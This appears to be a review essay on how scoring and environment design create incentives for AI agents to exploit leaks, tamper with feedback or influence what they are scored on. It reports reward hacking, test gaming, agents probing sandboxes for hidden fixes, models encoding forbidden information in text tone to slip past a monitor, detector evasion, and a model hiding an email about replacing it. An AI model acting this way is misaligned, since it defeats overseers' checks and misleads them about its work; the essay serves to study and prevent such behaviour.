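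The rule reverses where two arrows meet at a common effect. Suppose a burglar or a small earthquake can set off an alarm. Before the alarm goes off, the owner learns nothing about burglars from news of an earthquake. Once it has gone off, the same news makes a burglary less likely, because the earthquake could have set off the alarm. Observing a common effect, or something that follows from it, therefore opens a path that was blocked.

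In a simple diagram of the bug-fixing task, the bug shapes both the official fix and the hidden tests, and the score depends on the tests and the agent's patch. Seeing the official fix would help the agent because the fix gives information about the bug, and so about the tests that affect the score. An agent that had already read the tests in full would gain nothing more from the fix, because the fix is linked to the score only through the tests. Hiding the fix alone would not protect the score if the agent could still read the tests.

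That conclusion assumes a perfect reasoner. A real agent may read the tests and still be unable to write code that passes them, in which case seeing the fix would help it a great deal. Good's theorem rests on the same assumption. If the code and the bug report together determine the repair, a perfect reasoner gains nothing from seeing the fix. To apply the theory to real agents, designers have to treat whatever the agent can't work out as something it doesn't know.

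Everitt and colleagues also acknowledge that the diagram does not show which incentives are stronger, and that designers must know the causal relationships to draw it. It is most useful for ruling out incentives. The same diagrams can identify control incentives, where an agent gains by changing something rather than by learning it.

### Hiding race from a grade predictor

An agent's decisions can still depend on information that its designers have hidden from it. Everitt, Carey and colleagues show this with a hypothetical university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades. The university wants accurate predictions that don't treat applicants differently because of race or gender. In their example, race influences which high school a student attends, the school influences the quality of their education, and the quality of their education determines their grade. Gender has no effect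 on the grade. The model sees each applicant's gender and high school but not their race.

Gender is worthless under the test for valuable information, while the high school can be valuable. Race is also worthless, because it affects the grade only through the school, which the model is already given. A designer who relied on this test alone could miss that the model's predictions still depend on race. A student of another race might have gone to a different school and received a different prediction.

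Everitt and colleagues call this a *response incentive*. A fact has a response incentive when every optimal policy would, in some circumstances, decide differently if that fact were different. To check for one, they delete the arrows into the decision from observations that the test shows to be worthless. A response incentive is possible if a chain of arrows still leads from the fact to the decision. Here the arrow from gender is deleted, but the chain from race through the high school remains.

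The two ideas differ in the following example, which uses invented numbers. Suppose two schools are the same size, and 70% of students from the first get high grades, compared with 40% from the second. Half the students belong to one racial group and half to another. Eighty percent of one group attend the first school, compared with 20% of the other. The model predicts whether each student's grade will be high or low.

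| What the model sees | Share of predictions that are right |
|---|---|
| School | 65% |
| School and race | 65% |
| Race only | 59% |
| Neither | 55% |

When the model is given the school, adding race changes nothing. But even without race as an input, it predicts high grades for 80% of one group and 20% of the other. Hiding the school as well removes this difference but lowers accuracy by ten percentage points. Race then becomes useful for prediction, so if another input, such as a postcode, later let the model infer race, accuracy would rise by up to four points and the unequal treatment would return.

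Everitt and colleagues recommend removing the high school in their example, which is reasonable if equal treatment matters more to the university than accuracy. But a designer can't always find an input that is useful for the task and reveals nothing else. Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues study *representations*, the processed versions of data that machine learning systems use. They prove that any representation highly useful for its intended task must also let people infer some attribute other than the one it is meant to predict. Designers may still be able to hide a particular attribute, such as race, but they have to choose what to protect, because they can't protect everything and keep a useful input.

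### Which information is legitimate

Good's theorem and the diagrams apply equally to a bug report and a leaked fix, since seeing either can raise the agent's score. Someone has to decide which of them the agent may use. Data miners, who build predictive models from databases, faced this problem well before coding agents existed. *Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman et al., 2012) defines leakage as the introduction of information about the target, which is what the model is meant to predict, that should not legitimately be available to the model.

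Whether an input is legitimate depends on how people will use the model. A hospital that wants to predict infections can use what its staff know when a patient arrives, but not a prescription they write after the infection appears. Kaufman and colleagues recommend a *learn-predict separation*, in which whoever prepares the data marks what is legitimate for each case, for example by recording when each item became known. The model then learns only from inputs that would be legitimate for predicting that case.

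Records that keep changing can contain information about later events. *Medical Data Mining* (Rosset, Perlich and colleagues, 2009) describes an attempt to predict which companies would buy IBM products in the year after a cut-off date. The researchers wanted to use the text of the companies' websites, but had only the current versions. Some sites mentioned WebSphere, an IBM product, probably because the company had since bought it. A model trained on this text would use the word to predict a purchase. The researchers deleted the obvious product names by hand, but subtler traces may have remained.

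Rosset and colleagues found two more leaks in data mining competitions that they won in 2008. One competition asked entrants to detect breast cancer from mammogram data on 1,712 patients, of whom 118 had cancer. The patients' identification numbers should have been meaningless, but 36% of the 254 patients with numbers below 20,000 had cancer, compared with 1% of the 414 patients numbered between 100,000 and 500,000. The organisers later explained that they had combined data from different periods to get more cancer cases. The winning team noticed the pattern and gave its model the numbers as an extra input.

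Rosset and colleagues argue that whether that input was legitimate depends on how patients got their numbers. If patients got certain numbers because they had cancer, using the numbers is leakage. If the numbers merely reflected regions where cancer is more common, a model for use in those regions could legitimately use them, though it would be better to give it the region directly.

In the other competition, entrants had to identify hospital records of patients with pneumonia. The organisers deleted the pneumonia codes but left the rest of each record unchanged, so any test record that concerned a medical condition but listed no diagnosis was certain to be a pneumonia case. On an accuracy scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the researchers estimated that this leak alone would have scored 0.84. The second-placed team's whole model scored 0.83. The researchers' own entry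 used the leak explicitly and scored 0.88. It still scored 0.88 without that input, and they concluded that their software, which built inputs automatically from the linked hospital tables, had probably captured the leak in some other way.

That result shows that removing leaked answers from a test environment can itself leave a clue. It also shows that a model can exploit a leak without its developers knowing, which Rosset and colleagues regard as the real danger. They advise developers to explore the data with few preconceptions, investigate results that look too good, and try the model early under realistic conditions. Investigating results that look too good works best for large leaks, because the effect of a small leak may look just like a slight improvement in the model.

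Some leaks come from routine data preparation. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) studies several, including one from *target encoding*, which replaces a category such as a postcode with the average outcome for that category. If the average includes the case the model is meant to predict, the input contains part of the answer, or all of it when the postcode has only one resident.

Even after designers remove illegitimate inputs, a high score may not mean what they think. *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling* (2023) considers illnesses that doctors diagnose by an agreed definition based on physiological measurements. If researchers use that definition to label patients and also give the model the same measurements, the model can score well by learning to recalculate the definition. The measurements are legitimate inputs, since doctors use them too,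 but the model's accuracy would be poor evidence that it could recognise the illness in any other way.

Separation by time clearly rules out giving a coding agent the official fix, which the developers wrote after the bug report. The rule is harder to enforce here than in data mining, because an agent can run commands, search for material and even work out answers from repeated scores. A designer can't check everything the agent might find against a list of permitted inputs unless the list is used to restrict what the agent can access.

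### Channels that nobody had listed

Some systems have found channels that no designer would have anticipated. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (2002), by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, describes an evolutionary search that connected transistors on a real circuit board, testing many configurations and varying the ones that scored best. The aim was to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regularly repeating signal. Some of the high-scoring circuits picked up and amplified radio signals from nearby computers instead of generating their own, using the tracks on the circuit board as an antenna.

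The score measured oscillation in the output, which a circuit could produce by amplifying radio emissions from the office computers. Nobody had given the circuits a radio receiver, so a diagram of the intended experiment would probably have had no arrow from the computers to the circuit. The test of Everitt and colleagues would have missed this path, because it can only find paths in the diagram the designer has drawn. Running the search in a simulator would have closed the channel, unless the simulator included the computers' radio emissions. But the search could then have exploited any errors in the simulator.

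*CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Casey Chu, Andrey Zhmoginov and Mark Sandler, 2017) describes how the image translator CycleGAN passed hidden information through its own output. Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary. CycleGAN trains two neural networks together. In this case, one turned aerial photographs into street maps, and the other turned maps into photographs. Part of the score depended on how closely a photograph converted to a map and back matched the original.

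Chu and colleagues studied a pair of neural networks, the first of which turned photographs into street maps and the second of which turned the maps back into photographs. The reconstructed photographs contained details, such as dark spots on a white roof, that nobody could see in the maps. The researchers found that the first network had encoded these details in the map as a pattern of tiny colour variations, which the second network had learned to decode. By adding a similar pattern to an unrelated map, they could make the second network produce a photograph of their choosing.

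A colour image has plenty of room for a hidden pattern. An image 256 pixels wide and 256 high contains 196,608 colour values. If a network can change each value by the smallest possible step without anyone noticing, it can hide one bit in each, or about 24 kilobytes in total, which is roughly enough for a compressed photograph of the same dimensions.

This required no planning by either network, because training rewarded any pair of networks that preserved more detail over the round trip. The designers couldn't remove the channel, since the second network needed the map as its input. They could have left less room for hidden detail by adding random noise to the map or limiting it to a few colours. But those changes could also have damaged fine features that belonged on the map, and they would have made an exact round trip harder to achieve without hiding detail.

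## Influence over what the score depends on

An agent can also raise its score by changing something that the score depends on. The bug-fixing agent does this if it rewrites the test runner, but also when it repairs the code. Designers therefore have to work out which changes could raise the agent's score, and then decide which of those changes they are willing to reward.

### When an agent gains by changing something

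An agent may benefit from a change that it can't bring about. A chess program would benefit if its opponent resigned immediately, but as Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, the program may have no way to make this happen. An agent has a *control incentive* over a variable only if influencing that variable is one of the ways its decision affects its score.

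Suppose a recommender system earns a point per click and must choose between two posts. A polarising post earns 0.30 expected clicks directly and another 0.20 by changing the user's opinions, for a total of 0.50. A relevant post earns 0.35 expected clicks directly and doesn't change the user's opinions, so the polarising post scores higher. The system has a control incentive over the user's opinions if the polarising post's expected score would change were those opinions what they would have been after the relevant post. The score would fall to 0.30, so the system has this incentive.

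Everitt and colleagues define the incentive in the same way. Let *X* be the variable, *U* the score and *X*(*d*) the value that *X* would take under some alternative decision *d*. Write *U*(*X*(*d*)) for the score when the agent keeps its best decision but *X* takes that other value. There is a control incentive if, for every optimal policy and given what the agent has observed, some *d* makes

*E*[*U*(*X*(*d*))] ≠ *E*[*U*].

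Designers can often rule out a control incentive without any numbers, using the causal influence diagrams that also identify valuable information. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows a control incentive over a variable exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision to the variable and on to the score. As in the test for information, the incentive is impossible without a path, but a path shows only that some numbers would create it. Unlike in that test, the path must follow the arrows, because an agent can influence the effects of its decision but not the causes.

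In the recommender's diagram, arrows run from the posts to the user's later opinions and from those opinions to clicks, so the diagram allows a control incentive over later opinions. It allows none over the user's initial opinions, because the system can't influence them, although they affect clicks. The diagram also allows a control incentive over clicks, which the designers intended, and the test doesn't distinguish welcome incentives from unwelcome ones.

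In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) use the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for any change that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs. A recommender can cause it by changing what its users like, or by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict. The shift is sometimes desirable. For example, a system that warns drivers of collisions changes its own future data because drivers who heed it crash less often.

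The same test applies to an agent that can alter its own reward function. If an action can change the function, and the changed function computes later rewards, a path runs from the action through the function to the score. This is true whether the function is a file the agent can edit or the judgement of a user who rates it. A personal assistant trained on its user's satisfaction could raise its score by making the user easier to satisfy. Deducting points for such changes may not help, because an agent that rewrites its reward function can also remove the deduction.

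### Scoring an action as if it had changed nothing

Designers can instead let the agent make the change but not reward it for the result. For the recommender, Everitt and colleagues suggest replacing actual clicks with the clicks a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. The system can still raise its score by showing posts the user would like, but not by changing the user's opinions. The prediction must exclude the effects of earlier posts, which designers could ensure by training the model on how many clicks each post would get if shown alone.

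Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalise this approach. They call part of the world's state *delicate* if a reward for it is hard to specify and deliberate influence over it could easily do harm. A person's political beliefs may qualify, because designers may be unable to rank beliefs from better to worse, or may think it wrong to try. A *path-specific objective* counts only those effects of an action that do not pass through the delicate state. To compute it, the designer scores each action with the delicate state held at the value it would have had under a default action.

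Taking the user's opinions as the delicate state, and unchanged opinions as the default, reverses the ranking of the two posts.

| Post | Clicks earned directly | Clicks through changed opinions | Ordinary score | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarising | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Relevant | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The system now chooses the relevant post, and the platform gives up 0.15 expected clicks each time it faces this choice.

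Designers can set the default by simulating how the delicate state would develop under a policy they trust, forecasting it from how it usually develops, or freezing it at its current value. The default must not depend on the action being scored, because that would restore the agent's incentive to influence the state. For a bug-fixing agent, the default is easy to find. The designer runs the original tests on the submitted code, whatever the agent did to its own copy of them, and can usually arrange this by keeping the grader somewhere else. The default is harder to find for a user's opinions, because nobody can keep an unaltered copy of them.

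A path-specific objective holds a state at its default for scoring, which is different from penalising changes to it. A recommender that lost points whenever its users' opinions changed would score higher if it stopped them from changing their minds, even in response to good arguments. Under a path-specific objective, it gains nothing by changing or preserving their opinions.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt illustrate the difference with a small simulated world in which an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push them into a river. An agent trained on the ordinary reward pushes the person in and collects 10, while an agent scored as if the person were still on the path takes the long way and collects 1. If the researchers deduct 11 for the push, the ordinary agent's result becomes −1 and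 the other agent's stays at 1.

The researchers also tested a clumsy version of the second agent, which acted at random a tenth of the time. If it happened to knock the person into the river, it took the short way, since the path was now clear. Its average reward rose to 1.43, or 0.9 after the deduction for barging. So the agent will take advantage of an accident that it has no incentive to cause. In a world this simple, as the researchers acknowledge, the designers could just have penalised barging, but the method is meant for cases where nobody can write down the right penalty.

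### Answers that nobody reads

An *oracle*, a system that can only answer questions, can still influence what its score depends on. If investors believe its forecast of a company's profits, their belief may help make it true. An oracle rewarded for accuracy then has an incentive to choose a forecast for its effects.

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a *counterfactual oracle*, which earns reward only when nobody reads its answer. After the oracle answers, a random event occasionally hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits for the outcome, compares it with the answer and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Otherwise, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and people then read its answer. Since its reward never depends on what happens when someone reads its answer, the oracle does best to predict what would happen if nobody did.

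They tested this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the forecast, each company earned a fixed profit. If people did read it, the profit became 70% of that figure plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would earn 6 if nobody read the forecast, the counterfactual oracle learns to forecast 6, and once people read this the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of forecasts that people read would do better to forecast 10.5, because the profit would then match it: 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. In the experiment, the counterfactual oracle's error fell to zero only on forecasts that nobody read.

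So the design gives up accuracy about the world its users will live in. This is an advantage for some questions, such as those about future dangers, where users would like the answer to be wrong once people have acted on it. But the oracle can be trained only on questions that an automatic system can mark, and it learns only from the hidden answers. If one answer in 100 is hidden, it learns nothing from the other 99. To find out whether a medical treatment works, somebody has to carry out the treatment when the answer is hidden. Users also can't put the same question to a second oracle after an answer is hidden, because the first might then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which answers go unread only in the model the oracle uses for planning.

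All this assumes that the oracle has preferences only about the current question. In an online discussion, *problems with counterfactual oracles*, one participant worried that a sufficiently intelligent oracle might find a way to preserve itself before it shut down. Another replied that safety would require a way to ensure that the oracle had no preferences about later questions. Designers can limit the reward to one question, but, as Turner argued about reward in general, this does not determine what a trained system will pursue.

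### Feedback on an action the agent did not take

Sometimes an agent can interfere with every mechanism that carries feedback to it, and the designer has no protected copy of the score. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) addresses this case. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent receives feedback on the action it has just taken, so an action that corrupts the feedback can inflate its own evaluation. Under *decoupled approval*, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It takes the first and asks a supervisor about the second, and training updates the policy using the feedback on the second.

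Suppose the supervisor gives honest work an approval of 1 and tampering an approval of 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever feedback arrives next. In ordinary training, work earns 1 and tampering earns 10, so training favours tampering. If the agent instead uses decoupled approval and tampers in 10% of its actions, a question about work receives an average of 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2, and a question about tampering receives 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1. Tampering adds 1 to both averages, so work still scores higher. Individual results can still mislead, but the errors average out over many steps.

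Uesato and colleagues prove that the method works this way when tampering adds the same amount to the feedback on every action. They admit this assumption is too strong for many real settings, because some tampering may inflate only the feedback on itself. If the extra 10 arrived only when the question was about tampering, an agent that tampered in 5% of its actions would receive an average of 0.5 for tampering and 1 for work. If it tampered in more than 10% of its actions, the average for tampering would be higher than for work. The method might therefore keep tampering rare if it starts out rare, but fail to remove it once it is common. Uesato and colleagues suspect that something similar holds more generally, but leave the question open.

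Their main experiment used a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples and can unlock a door to reach a large apple. The agent's feedback was stored as the distance between two blocks that the agent could push or throw. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the feedback was ever off by more than a fixed amount. These are the results for ordinary training and for the approval methods based on policy gradients, a standard family of learning algorithms.

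| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward that the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row is the ideal, and its 6% tampering rate presumably reflects accidents, since that agent gained nothing from moving the blocks. Decoupled approval matched this rate with a return about 7% lower. It did less well with another algorithm, Q-learning, reducing tampering from 26% to 12%. The detector had worked well on an agent that trained without it, but the agent that trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

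The 7% doesn't include the work of supplying approval, which may be the largest burden. In this experiment, the approval came from a neural network that had already learned the task from true rewards. Without such a network, people would have to supply it by judging the long-term merits of actions the agent never carried out.

### Optimising one step at a time

Most of the fall in tampering came from replacing reward with approval, before the researchers added decoupling. The agents trained on approval were *myopic*, meaning they chose each action only for the feedback on that action. The version without decoupling still threw a block when it came across one while gathering apples, but it did not go looking for blocks, because a myopic agent gains nothing by creating an opportunity to tamper later.

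Setting a learning algorithm to ignore future rewards is not always enough to make an agent myopic. Krueger and colleagues show this with a game in which an agent effectively plays against its own past self. Cooperating reduces its reward by 0.5 in the current round and adds 1 in the next. A myopic agent should therefore never cooperate, and ordinary myopic learners almost never did. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. Many of the learners now cooperated. Learners that had cooperated earlier had higher rewards when the best were chosen for copying, so population-based training selected for far-sighted behaviour even though each learner's own training was myopic.

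An incentive can affect a myopic learner even without an outer process. In three of five runs, a Q-learning agent that ignored future rewards cooperated 80–90% of the time. It usually repeated its previous action. It therefore mostly received 0 for cooperating after cooperating and −0.5 for defecting after defecting, which made cooperation look better than it was.

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, *context swapping*, moves learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment benefits the next learner to arrive. In these tests it reduced cooperation nearly to the level seen in ordinary learners, although in the least favourable settings cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time.

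A purely myopic agent, which maximises only immediate reward, may be useless on tasks that need preparation. Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) addresses this by training an agent to maximise the immediate reward for each step plus an overseer's estimate of how useful that step will be later (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). The overseer makes this estimate without seeing the step's outcome. The agent can then learn long plans, but only ones made up of steps whose value the overseer can see in advance.

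In one MONA experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on how much they covered. Suppose that trivial and thorough tests both earn 0.9, and that the model's code then earns 1 for passing all the trivial tests or 0.5 for passing half the thorough ones. Ordinary training favours trivial tests because they lead to a total reward of 1.9 rather than 1.4. Under MONA, the reward for writing the tests is 0.9 either way, so training doesn't favour tests that are easier to pass later. The results matched this reasoning. Ordinary training produced simple tests and poor code with a high measured reward. With the same feedback, MONA earned a lower measured reward, but its code did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

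In a second experiment, a model first rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, while a monitor penalised any mention of it. The model then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summary, making the same finances sound worse for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor did not detect this. The model trained with MONA did about as well as is possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality on an application did not affect its decisions.

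The third experiment used a grid world in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera and push in two. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures for a neural network agent from the original project's released data. With ordinary training, the agent hacked the reward in 91.5% of episodes and did the task as intended in 7.7%. With MONA and ideal approval, the figures were 0% and 99.9%.

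Ideal approval is hard to get, and an overseer may be tempted to improve it by looking at results. In the loan task, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model make the decision and used the outcome as approval for the summary. The model again learned to pass on the applicant's nationality through the tone of the summary, because this now raised its approval immediately. Approval must therefore depend on whether a step looks sensible to the overseer, not on what it leads to. Heath instead tried approval from small trained classifiers. The best run showed no hacking, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes this low rate to too little training, which is plausible because the run lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original. The run is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, since an agent that rarely manages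 the task has had little chance to discover the hack.

MONA also can't find good plans that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37", which baffled expert Go players before they came to see it as brilliant. An overseer who shared their first reaction would have given it low approval. The researchers therefore did not recommend MONA for 2025 systems, whose reward hacking they thought developers could still detect and correct.

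MONA also does not prevent exploits that take a single step. In the programming experiment, the model could still special-case the tests. Each step has to be small enough for the overseer to judge. If a bug-fixing agent submits a whole patch as one step, any trick within the patch that fools the grader is a single-step exploit. The agent also still has an incentive to make its current step look better to the overseer than it is.

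### Side effects and effects that nobody can measure

An agent with no incentive to change something may change it anyway. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt say their method makes an agent safe only if the delicate state is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which comes apart under the right pressure in the right places but survives clumsy handling.

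Their own recommender experiment shows what happens without stability. It used a simulation by Krueger and colleagues in which users become more interested in the topics the system shows them. Krueger and colleagues had found that population-based training made the recommender more accurate but also changed users' interests faster and further. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt treated those interests as the delicate state and held them at a default when choosing which recommenders to copy. Interests still drifted, but had drifted less by the end, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% extra training time. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they showed users the same topics repeatedly. Context swapping slowed the drift at first but eventually increased it by making the recommender more accurate.

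Path-specific objectives also require designers to say in advance what is delicate. The engineers who evolved an oscillator and got a radio receiver could not have held the emissions of nearby computers at a default value, because they didn't know that those emissions mattered. In the recommender simulation, the researchers chose to protect users' interests but not their loyalty to the service, because they thought a good service may fairly earn loyalty, though another designer might have chosen differently. Decoupled approval and MONA don't require designers to specify what is delicate, but they depend on the supervisor's judgement.

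Even when designers have correctly identified the delicate state, they may be unable to calculate the score. An experiment can show the effects over a single step, but usually not over several. Suppose a post makes a user visit more often. The extra visits lead to more clicks, which should count towards the score, but they also expose the user to more posts that change their opinions, and any clicks caused by that change should be excluded. To score the post, a designer needs to know how often the user would click after visiting more often but with the opinions of someone who had visited at the usual rate. No experiment can put a user in both conditions at once, and comparing groups of users doesn't solve the problem without further assumptions about how the two effects combine. A simulator can compute the answer, but it has to model the delicate state accurately, which is much easier for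 a person standing on a path in a grid world than for a real person's opinions.

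## Which open routes are actually taken

An optimiser will use only some of the routes that an environment leaves open. If the argument for expecting exploits is right, the optimiser should use the routes that its search reaches, that score better than honest work, and that nothing in the agent discourages. Experiments from 2026 test these conditions, both during training and in finished models.

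### Predicting the first exploit

When no simple rule can check an answer, developers often have a second language model compare it with the correct one and decide whether it earns a reward. Some of these judges accept answers that contain only an opening bracket or the words "Thought process:". Developers can find such mistakes by testing the judge, but they can't tell from the tests which mistake a model in training will learn to exploit.

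Lyu and colleagues propose that whether a model takes up an exploit depends on the exploit's *exposure*, which is how often the model produces it multiplied by how often the judge accepts it. Multiplying exposure by the number of responses in a training step gives the expected number of rewarded exploits per step. With 256 responses per step, an exploit that the model produces 2% of the time and the judge accepts 61% of the time is rewarded about 3.1 times per step (256 × 0.02 × 0.61). One that the model produces 1% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of the time is rewarded about 2.3 times. The first exploit should take hold sooner, even though the judge accepts the second at a higher rate.

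To test this, the researchers needed a model that tried exploits often enough to be rewarded for them. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model almost never did. Only 19 of its 174,760 sampled responses matched any of 14 known exploits, which would give less than 0.03 rewards per step even if the judge accepted them all. So they first fine-tuned the model on its own correct answers, with some replaced by exploits. Each exploit made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these shares across three versions of the model, so an exploit common in one version was rare in another while the judges' weaknesses stayed the same.

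They then carried out 36 training runs with seven judges. Four judges had runs on both hard and easy problems, and the other three on hard problems only. Three of the 36 runs used a model with no planted exploits. They counted an exploit as having taken hold when its share of the model's test answers had risen by at least five percentage points at two checks in a row. This happened in 12 runs, and in all 12 the first exploit to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified that exploit in six runs, and the model's production rate alone did so in two.

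In six further runs, the researchers planted only two exploits, chosen so that exposure and one of its two factors gave different predictions of which would take hold sooner. Two of these runs closely resembled the example above. The judge accepted one exploit 61% of the time and the other 90%, but the model produced the first in about 2.1% of its answers and the second in only 0.4% to 0.6%. As exposure predicted, the first exploit took hold sooner in both runs. Exposure also correctly predicted which exploit would take hold sooner in the other four runs, and in all six that exploit took hold within the range of steps the researchers had predicted. These runs are less artificial than the main ones, because planted exploits made up less than 4% of the fine-tuning examples instead of about a quarter.

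Exploits with higher exposure also took hold earlier, and the number of steps this took was roughly inversely proportional to exposure. In the main runs, exploits collected between 234 and 804 rewards before taking hold. No exploit with an exposure below 1.92 rewards per step took hold within the 300 steps of training.

A judge that is more accurate overall can still be easier to exploit. One judge correctly graded 97.9% of a balanced sample of the model's ordinary answers, compared with 93.3% for another. But the more accurate judge accepted a single bracket as an answer on 63% of problems, while the other did so on 13%. The model learned to exploit the more accurate judge in all three runs on hard problems, and the less accurate one in only one run. Ordinary answers seldom consist of a single bracket, so testing a judge on them is a poor way to detect this weakness.

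The model learned exploits only on hard problems, which it solved about 17% of the time before training, and not on easy ones, which it solved about 76% of the time. The training method partly explains this. It compares each response with seven others to the same problem and strengthens those that score above the group's average. An accepted response gets a weight of about 2.5 if it is the only one of the eight the judge accepts, but about 0.5 if the judge accepts six. An accepted exploit is often the only success in its group on a hard problem, while on an easy problem it competes with correct answers, which the judge may accept more often. So a model can learn to cheat mainly on hard problems without any planning.

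Exposure predicts which exploit comes first but not what happens afterwards. In three of the six two-exploit runs, the other planted exploit later took over because the judge accepted it more often. Once the first exploit fills most of a group, only a response that the judge accepts more often can score above the average. A developer therefore can't assume that an exploit with low exposure at the start of training will stay harmless.

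The evidence is also limited to one small model and 14 exploits that researchers already knew about, and the 12 successful predictions in the main runs involve only three starting versions of the model. The method can't measure the exposure of an exploit that nobody has listed. When developers do have a list, though, the check needs only about 5% as many sampled responses as one training run.

### Searching when there is nothing to find

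Closing a route reduces its exposure to zero, because the grader no longer has anything to reward, but a model may still try it. Gui tested this with 20 repair tasks from the Linux kernel, FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. Eight models from five Chinese developers attempted each task three times, as did Claude Opus 4.8, the baseline. The models could read the project but not change it. Gui had blocked the network and removed every later commit, so any search for the official fix would fail.

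Nearly every model searched for it anyway. They typically worked honestly at first and searched when they got stuck. Some looked for later work in the project's history, and some also inspected the underlying storage, where deleted versions can survive. Others searched the rest of the computer for a newer copy of the code or for the hidden tests, or checked whether the network block really worked. Gui treats these searches as increasingly serious because each goes further beyond what an engineer would have reason to do. On a developer's own computer, the widest searches could have reached other projects and stored passwords.

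The attempts were more common on harder tasks. No model searched on two of the simplest tasks, correcting an email address in a copyright notice and adding a standard label for an image format. Gui measured difficulty by how much a model's score varied from one try to the next. This measure is imperfect because a model that fails every time also scores consistently.

Some models behaved suspiciously much more often than others. On the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks, Gui recorded suspicious behaviour by both MiniMax models on nine and by Kimi K2.7 Code on one. Across all 20 tasks, Gui recorded it once for Claude Opus 4.8, which had checked which software packages were installed. Gui considers this ordinary engineering because the task was to fix a build failure.

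If the models learned to search while training in leaky environments, as Gui argues, they may succeed the next time they work in one. The results for Claude Opus 4.8 fit this explanation, since all the models had the same tools and instructions. But the results don't show how its training differed. Anthropic might have used cleaner environments, penalised searching, or trained the model not to use such routes. Gui did not test any GPT models.

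Another audit suggests that Claude Opus 4.8 does look up answers. Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, examined 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro, using a language model that was not told which runs had passed. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) report in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* that this auditor found the agent had looked up the published fix in 57% of cases and searched the project's history in 9%. Rogero (2026) reports in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that Cursor judged the agent to have retrieved a known solution in 63% of its successful repairs.

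The model's restraint in one set of runs did not carry over to the other. Cursor used a public test set with answers that the agent could reach, while Gui used private tasks in a closed, read-only environment, and the model's settings may have differed too. The availability of answers can't fully explain the difference in behaviour, because Gui counted failed searches as well as successful ones. Perhaps the model is more inclined to look things up when it has a working network connection or is supposed to produce a finished repair.

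### What reasoning training changes

Many recent models have had *reasoning training*, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model writes out its reasoning and earns a reward if the final answer is right. Developers use it mostly on mathematics and code, because programs can check the answers. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) investigated whether this training makes models more likely to exploit flaws in their instructions or scoring.

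Researchers built eight settings, five of which do not involve coding. In one, the model handles customer service and has to send each customer a link for rating the conversation. It games the score if it withholds the link from angry customers more often than from friendly ones. In another, the model sorts a user's email and can hide a message that recommends replacing it with a better assistant. In two settings, the model has to write a program, but one of the tests is incorrect, so the program can pass every test only by reproducing the mistake. All the leading models they tested exploited at least some opportunities in most of the settings.

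One comparison covered four pairs of openly available models. In each pair, the developer had made the second model by giving the first more training, including reinforcement learning for reasoning. The second model exploited its task more often than the first in every pair, by 32% to 170% in relative terms. The smallest increase probably understates the effect, because the first model in that pair had already learned from the written reasoning of other reasoning models.

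The rate rose by an average of 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. This is roughly what one would expect if models had learned coding exploits in training and applied some of that learning elsewhere. But the researchers could not see the training runs, so they couldn't tell whether training had rewarded particular exploits or taught a style of reasoning that makes exploits more likely. Part of the increase also reflects skill, since some earlier models made too little progress on the more complicated tasks to exploit them.

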